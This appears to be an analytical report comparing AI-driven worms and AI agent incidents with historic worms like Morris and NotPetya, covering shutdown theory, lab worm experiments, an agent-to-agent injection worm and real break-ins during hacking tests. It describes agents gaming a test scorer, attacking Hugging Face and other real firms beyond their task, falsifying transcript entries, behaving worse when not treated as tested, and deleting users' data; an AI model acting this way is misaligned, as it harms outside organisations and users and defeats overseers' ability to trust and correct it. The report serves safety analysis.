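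The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem about when an AI system will interfere with its shutdown button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes a system that can leave the button alone, try to stop anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. On Thornley's assumptions, the system will try to keep the button unpressed if it prefers what it expects to happen that way, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen then. One assumption is that the system cares only about results and not about whether it has tampered with the button, so the theorem doesn't cover a system trained to object to tampering. Thorstad also argues that preferences can depend on what someone has asked for, and gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something unpleasant it has found on a walk but drops it when he tells it to.

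The third goal, a higher test score, is plausible because developers often train AI systems by scoring their work, and a system might come to pursue the score itself. Omohundro imagined his chess robot having an internal counter of games won. If its goal were to make that number as large as possible, it could stop playing chess and change the number. It would need a worm only if the counter were on a computer it couldn't reach directly, and it would have no reason to damage the machines in between.

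An altered score might do little harm, but it could do a lot if people relied on it to decide whether a system was safe to use. Once the system had raised its score, it would have reason to stop anyone from correcting it, so it might also try to avoid shutdown. If its goal were instead to do the task well, changing the score wouldn't help, and it might look for more computing power.

None of these goals requires erasing as many strangers' files as possible. A payload that does this is mainly useful to someone who wants the destruction itself, and that goal would most obviously come from a human attacker.

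### Whether AI systems will pursue goals this steadily

Real AI systems may not pursue a single goal as steadily as these invented ones do. Amodei considers the idea that they will one of the most important hidden assumptions in the argument that AI will inevitably seek power. He thinks language models pick up many humanlike motives and "personas" from their training text, and that later training mostly selects among these instead of giving a model one new goal.

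Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models fail consistently or at random. They gave each model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, such as choosing the same wrong answer every time. Variance is how much the results differ from one attempt to the next. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". If bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, error-incoherence is 75 per cent. In their tests, which included science questions and programming tasks, failures became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. The researchers predicted that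 future AI systems would sometimes cause "industrial accidents" but would be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

This fits an agent that does damage during an ordinary task better than it fits a system with a plan of its own, but it is limited evidence against such plans. Error-incoherence measures the share of errors that are random, not the number of errors. Most of the tasks had known right answers, and the leading models in the study, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, came out in 2025. Amodei expects AI systems to become more coherent over long periods as they take on longer tasks, and thinks some of their strange behaviour will be focused and persistent.

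Random behavior isn't restraint either, because it makes some damage almost certain, though it makes the worst outcome much less likely. Suppose an AI worm infected 12,000 machines, as Witty did, and had a one in 1,000 chance of wiping each one by mistake. It would wipe about 12, and the chance of it wiping none is only about six in a million. A system following a consistent plan might wipe none or all 12,000, and recovering from 12,000 wiped machines is far harder than recovering from 12.

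### Whether training could work better than the law

Training might restrain AI systems more reliably than the law restrained worm authors. The law usually acts after the damage is done, and only on people who are caught, whereas training can affect every decision beforehand, and developers can test a system before they release it. Thorstad adds that language models already show a good understanding of morality. He asked GPT-4o, which he called far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons.

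But a good answer to a question doesn't show what a system would do over weeks of unsupervised work. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of its pre-release tests as tests. A test model behaved worse when Anthropic's researchers altered its inner workings so that it no longer treated the situation as a test. Systems may therefore behave worse in use than in tests. Amodei also worries about AI companies that take less care over training than Anthropic does.

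Training may well restrain most AI systems better than the law restrained most worm authors. But the worst outbreaks come from the exceptions. A single group released NotPetya, though most worm authors never released anything like it.

### Whether lack of restraint means an aim to destroy

A system can lack restraint without wanting to destroy anything. Thorstad's main objection to the instrumental argument is that an agent won't necessarily do something just because it would help the agent. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Predicting a catastrophe would require showing that AI systems will seek power to an extreme degree and accept terrible consequences for people.

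He makes a similar point about shutdown. A system may value people's preferences and wellbeing as well as its task, so avoiding shutdown could serve one of its goals but work against another. In the experiments he reviews, clearer instructions eliminated nearly all of the models' resistance to shutdown.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the instrumental argument. He models an agent whose goals we know nothing about by treating every possible outcome as equally likely to be the one it prefers. He concludes that power tends to be useful to such an agent, but that without knowing its goals we often can't tell which option gives it more power, so we can't predict what it will choose. If we didn't know a system's goals, we probably couldn't say whether it would gain more power by keeping 10,000 ordinary computers or by disabling one important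 control centre. Tarsney thinks predictions are more reliable for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, a chance few worm outbreaks would offer.

Shutdown may be easier to reason about than power in general. The philosopher Gallow argued that randomly chosen desires create only a bias towards particular choices. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that if a goal takes time to achieve, an early shutdown must reduce how much of it the system achieves, whether or not there is a general theory about random desires. But the paper concedes that this gives the system an incentive of unknown strength to avoid shutdown, which isn't enough to predict what it will do.

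These criticisms are convincing objections to the claim that AI systems will set out to destroy computers. They are much less reassuring about recovery, because a system that is merely indifferent to its victims can still destroy their data, as NotPetya's reckless attackers did outside Ukraine.

A worm that spares machines because it needs them could also stop sparing them when defenders start to remove it, because the machines are about to become useless to it and the people cleaning them have become a threat. Bostrom warned against relying on this kind of restraint to keep an AI system safe, because the system's behaviour could change as soon as harming people served its goal better than cooperating with them. Mini Shai-Hulud was programmed to make a similar change, with its wiper triggered when a stolen token was cancelled. A capable AI system might make the same change without anyone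 having programmed it, so defenders should make sure that their backups are offline before they start removing it.

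## What AI-driven worms and AI agents have done so far

By late 2026 there was some direct evidence of what AI systems do once they get into other people's computers. Researchers had built AI-driven worms in laboratories, AI agents had broken into real companies during tests, and coding agents had deleted data while doing ordinary work. Nobody set out to measure restraint in these cases, so the evidence about it is indirect and comes from the systems' goals and what their victims lost.

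### A worm that plans its own attacks

Guan and colleagues released their worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. On average it correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The longest chain of infections reached seven generations. Guan and colleagues report that the worm exploited 73.8 per cent of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 per cent. The higher figure is 23.1 divided by 31.3, so it seems to be the share of identified vulnerabilities that the worm exploited.

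The worm carried no destructive payload. Its goal was to take over as many machines as possible, and everything else it did on them, such as collecting passwords and keeping its access open, served that goal. It still caused some damage as a side effect. Only 44 per cent of its attacks worked, mostly because it wrote faulty attack code, and it kept retrying. Some later attacks failed because the target service had stopped responding, probably after an earlier attempt had broken it.

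The 15 main runs didn't fully test how much the worm depended on captured machines, because the researchers were short of graphics chips and ran its language model on a shared pool of 30 outside the network. In a separate test, the worm set up a working model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts. Only five of the 33 machines were supposed to have suitable chips, but the worm also used the others to relay queries. In the main runs, each copy sent its queries back through the machine that had infected it, so wiping that machine could have cut off every copy further down the chain.

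Guan and colleagues reported that the worm took about five days to reach half the network, whereas Slammer reached nearly all its victims in ten minutes. The worm spread at a roughly steady rate from the start rather than exponentially, probably because each run had a fixed share of computing power, enough for about ten queries at a time, so new copies had to wait. A worm that gained computing power from the machines it captured might speed up as it spread.

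Nobody had to recover from these outbreaks, but a real one would be harder to clean up than those of most worms without a destructive payload. An ordinary worm stops spreading once everyone has patched the flaws it uses. The AI-driven worm looked for whatever weakness each machine had, including reused passwords, and its surviving copies could reinfect a machine that someone had cleaned. It also read public security notices and used them to exploit three flaws disclosed after its model's training had ended, succeeding in 41 of 67 attempts. Recovery would therefore require finding and fixing every serious weakness on every machine, which would make it more expensive even though the payload is no worse.

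The main reason for doubt is that the researchers deliberately made the test network vulnerable. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points this out, and treats the experiment as better evidence that a worm can adapt than that it could operate unnoticed. It adds that dividing up the network, isolating machines, cancelling stolen passwords and patching would all still hinder the worm. Guan and colleagues acknowledged most of this. Every machine had at least one flaw, none had antivirus software or an active firewall, and each could reach all the others. If only one machine in ten had been vulnerable, and the worm had spent as long on each secure machine as on each vulnerable one, it would have taken about ten times as long to find each new victim. Guan and colleagues' paper had also not been peer reviewed when Mogensen (2026) reported on it that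 June in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns as it spreads*.

Nicolas Papernot, who led the research, stressed in The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* that a human still launches such a worm. That person also chooses the payload. The worm destroyed no files because the researchers never asked it to, so the experiment did not test whether the worm's model would have refused.

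### A worm for cheap devices

In October 2026 Anthropic published research on a worm that would carry a language model and run on household devices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that GLM-5.2, a very large open-weight model, spread software across eight simulated devices in four of five trials and reached seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 itself ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on the devices. None of the other open-weight models Anthropic tested could complete the process without help.

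The hardware is a severe limit for now. Fifteen real TV boxes working together produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, so a 300-token paragraph would take them nearly 13 minutes. A worm that relied on such hardware would need a great many working devices.

Anthropic's researchers made what they called rough estimates of how far such a worm could spread, based on Kimwolf, a botnet that had infected more than two million devices. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told AFP that the work was unsurprising but that nobody had independently verified it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026).

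### A worm that passes between AI agents

Some worms could spread through what AI agents read. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested one on OpenClaw, which runs personal AI agents and had more than 40,000 active installations. An infected agent passed the worm's instructions to other agents it dealt with, and they adopted the instructions as their own.

The researchers tried three routes of infection and three payloads on agents running five different language models, in 2,250 trials. The payloads collected information about the computer, used up its resources, or fetched further instructions from the attacker. Of the attacks, 63 per cent succeeded. Some models were good at blocking payloads, but infection through add-ons that agents install to gain new skills worked against all five models and succeeded 82 per cent of the time.

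This suggests that a defence can block a worm's payload without stopping its spread. Weaver and colleagues treated the two as independent choices for the attacker, and here they seem to be separate problems for the defender too. An agent that refuses the payload might still pass the worm on to someone whose agent doesn't refuse. The payload that fetches orders adds a further risk, because the attacker could start with something harmless and switch to deleting files later.

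Unlike Slammer, the worm could degrade as it spread, because agents that passed it on as ordinary text tended to reword it until it no longer worked. The longest chains reached five agents. OpenClaw's option for isolating agents from the rest of the computer stopped the attack completely, but Zhang and colleagues found that none of the public configurations they examined had the critical protections turned on.

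### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proved it had succeeded. Some tasks had mistakenly been made impossible. The most detailed account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research.

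About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had started all the agents, and they did not spread by copying themselves onto Hugging Face's machines, so this was not a worm outbreak.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and were less interested in stealing the answers. They had worked out how to produce the right flags within hours of making contact. But they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained a flag and to fail them for cheating. As METR understood it, OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking Hugging Face, an outside company.

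The damage was limited. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and exposed some private data, along with credentials for the company's internal messaging system. Some agents also copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI said customer data, products and service were unaffected. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed anything unusual on its own side.

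By that account, there was little to restore, although replacing credentials would not make the leaked data private again. The agents also interfered with the evidence. METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained false entries that made it look as though an agent had run a different command from the one it ran. All the examples METR saw were small.

The agents showed little restraint. Many joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, an online discussion of the report, includes the reasoning of one agent that refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. About 500 of the 1,200 agents never joined, but many of these may have finished before the attack began rather than refused, since most of the agents using the message board on the afternoon of 11 July were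 taking part.

The prospect of being stopped also failed to deter some of the agents. METR found that some took part in experiments that risked their own tasks to gain information for the group. AND Magazine's *Part 2* reports that some deliberately ended their own runs, which the agents called accepting "permadeath". But ending one run is a much smaller loss than retraining or deleting the whole model, so this is weak evidence about how an AI system would respond to those threats.

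METR's findings have limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, though they said the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but METR said nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

### Anthropic's break-ins

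After OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic checked its own hacking tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the tests. In every case the model was looking for a flag, a hidden piece of text that hacking tests use as the target.

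The models behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public registry of Python software. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems.

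The third model, an internal research prototype, had scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broken into one company's application by the time it concluded that the target was real and stopped. Nobody had told it to stop. This is the clearest example of restraint by an AI system in any of these incidents, although it came late.

Anthropic did not report that the models had deleted anything. The victims mainly had to find out what the models had taken, change their credentials and fix the security holes. The registry's own security system removed the package, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. Unlike the Morris worm and Slammer, these break-ins caused no overload that would have exposed them. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic told the victims on 27 July. If a model had altered records in April, some backups might no longer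 have held a clean copy by late July.

Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, and said it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that reading. Its account supports that reading for the prototype, but less so for Opus 4.7, which continued its attack after identifying the target as a real company. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in tests by the same supplier, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

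Another case, in October, shows how much an agent's instructions can matter. Trajectory Labs, a research company, told agents to obtain official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and never to give up. About 40 of them began probing the website of Epoch AI, the organisation behind the problem set, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. Trajectory Labs said the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch could not confirm. Epoch noticed the activity and set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours it logged 487 messages and 36,411 requests to a test page it had prepared. The requests averaged between three and four a second, far too few to cause an overload like Slammer's.

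### Deleting data by accident

The clearest damage by AI agents so far has been to data, during work meant to help their users. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reported that the coding tool Cursor had deleted a company's database in nine seconds. The agent was running a Claude model. After hitting an obstacle, it treated deleting a storage volume as the only way forward, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Nobody had asked it to delete the volume, and nine seconds was too short for anyone to intervene, so the company's chances of recovering the data depended on what copies already existed.

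Two later cases show how much recovery depends on having a backup. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes. When he returned from lunch, Claude told him it had accidentally deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. He recovered the files through Dropbox, an online storage service. In October 2026, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television season. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reported that months of work were gone and the show could not air, so its makers apparently had no usable backup.

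There is no sign of intent to harm in either accident, so an attacker's restraint can't explain why one victim recovered and the other didn't. The victims' preparation can explain the difference, but the comparison is limited because each accident hit only one victim.

Researchers at Texas A&M University recreated such accidents offline to find out why they happen, according to HeadTopics' *本番DB削除、単位違いの送金……AIエージェントの“やらかし”108件の再現性をテスト*. They built 108 tests from reported incidents, 62 of which involved no attacker. In those 62, the agents missed ordinary traps such as a test system that shared its database with the live one. The researchers reproduced the original damage in 96 of the 108 tests, though some required older or weaker models or changes to the setup. The five current models tested repeated the mistakes at most about 30 per cent of the time.

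Of the 72 tests that ended in real damage, 23 involved an agent acting on the wrong thing and 21 involved an agent that could take a serious step without confirmation or a limit. Repeating a rule such as "don't change this" in the agent's instructions did not prevent most of the damage. If that holds generally, limiting what an agent can delete will protect a company better than telling the agent to be careful.

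### Comparison with Morris and NotPetya

The table compares the cases with the two older outbreaks. Its last column is a judgement about intent and effect, because of the AI systems, only Guan and colleagues' worm spread by copying itself.

| Case | Apparent aim | Damage | Recovery | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues' worm | Take over as many machines as possible, as designed | Some services on the test network stopped responding | Not tested | Morris |
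| Hugging Face | Learn how a test was scored | Private data and credentials exposed | Service unaffected, according to OpenAI; leaked data can't reliably be made private again | Morris |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Find a flag in a hacking exercise | Credentials stolen; a malicious package ran on 15 systems | Began in late July for the two victims Anthropic reached | Morris, with some of NotPetya's recklessness |
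| Law professor's files | Correct page numbers | Notes and syllabus deleted | Restored from Dropbox | NotPetya in effect only |
| Television season | Not known | Finished edit deleted | Months of work to redo | NotPetya in effect only |

Like the Morris worm, the break-ins began as experiments and harmed outsiders whom the organisers had not meant to involve. OpenAI and Anthropic misjudged how well they had contained their tests, much as Morris misjudged how fast his worm would multiply. The agents themselves were less like Morris, who knew that he was breaking into other people's computers. For most of their runs, the Claude models treated everything around them as simulated.

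None of the cases closely resembles NotPetya, whose makers apparently set out to destroy data. Opus 4.7's conduct was the most similar, because it kept attacking a company after identifying the company as real, but it was looking for a flag, which did not require destroying anything. The accidental deletions came closest to NotPetya's effect.

The lack of deliberate destruction so far offers little reassurance. Suppose that half of all break-ins by AI agents ended with the agent wiping its victim's data. Four in a row without any wiping, such as the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's first three incidents, would still happen one time in 16. The four also aren't a random sample. In all of them, the agents were trying to do well in a test, and deleting a stranger's files would not have helped. An agent that expected its victim to shut it down might have had a reason to delete them, according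 to the argument from instrumental goals, but none of these tests created that situation.

The test conditions could also make AI systems look more dangerous than they are in ordinary use. Anthropic ran its models without the monitoring and filters it adds for customers, which it said would have blocked what the models did. OpenAI's agents included a research prototype that METR described as highly persistent.

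The evidence from these incidents about stronger systems is mixed. Anthropic's newest model was the only one of its three to stop unprompted, which might mean that more advanced models behave better, but Anthropic warned against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the attack's investigators, calls it a major warning shot that might be the last. Amodei, quoted by IBTimes UK, predicted that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a lasting botnet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a forecast of what such a swarm could do, and the incidents so far can't confirm it. Even in his scenario, the botnet would need most of the machines to keep working.

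People may also blame AI attacks for outages that, like the CrowdStrike failure, involved no attacker. After outages in November 2026 at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority, homeland security secretary Markwayne Mullin said a technology contact of his suspected a superintelligence. IBTimes UK reported that investigators had instead traced the outages to a network capacity problem, a software bug and the installation of a router.

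Chandrasekaran thought the biggest current danger was people using AI to improve their own attacks. An FBI alert that November supports his view. According to AND Magazine's account of the alert, hackers were using a freely available AI tool to automate break-ins, from surveying a target to stealing its data.
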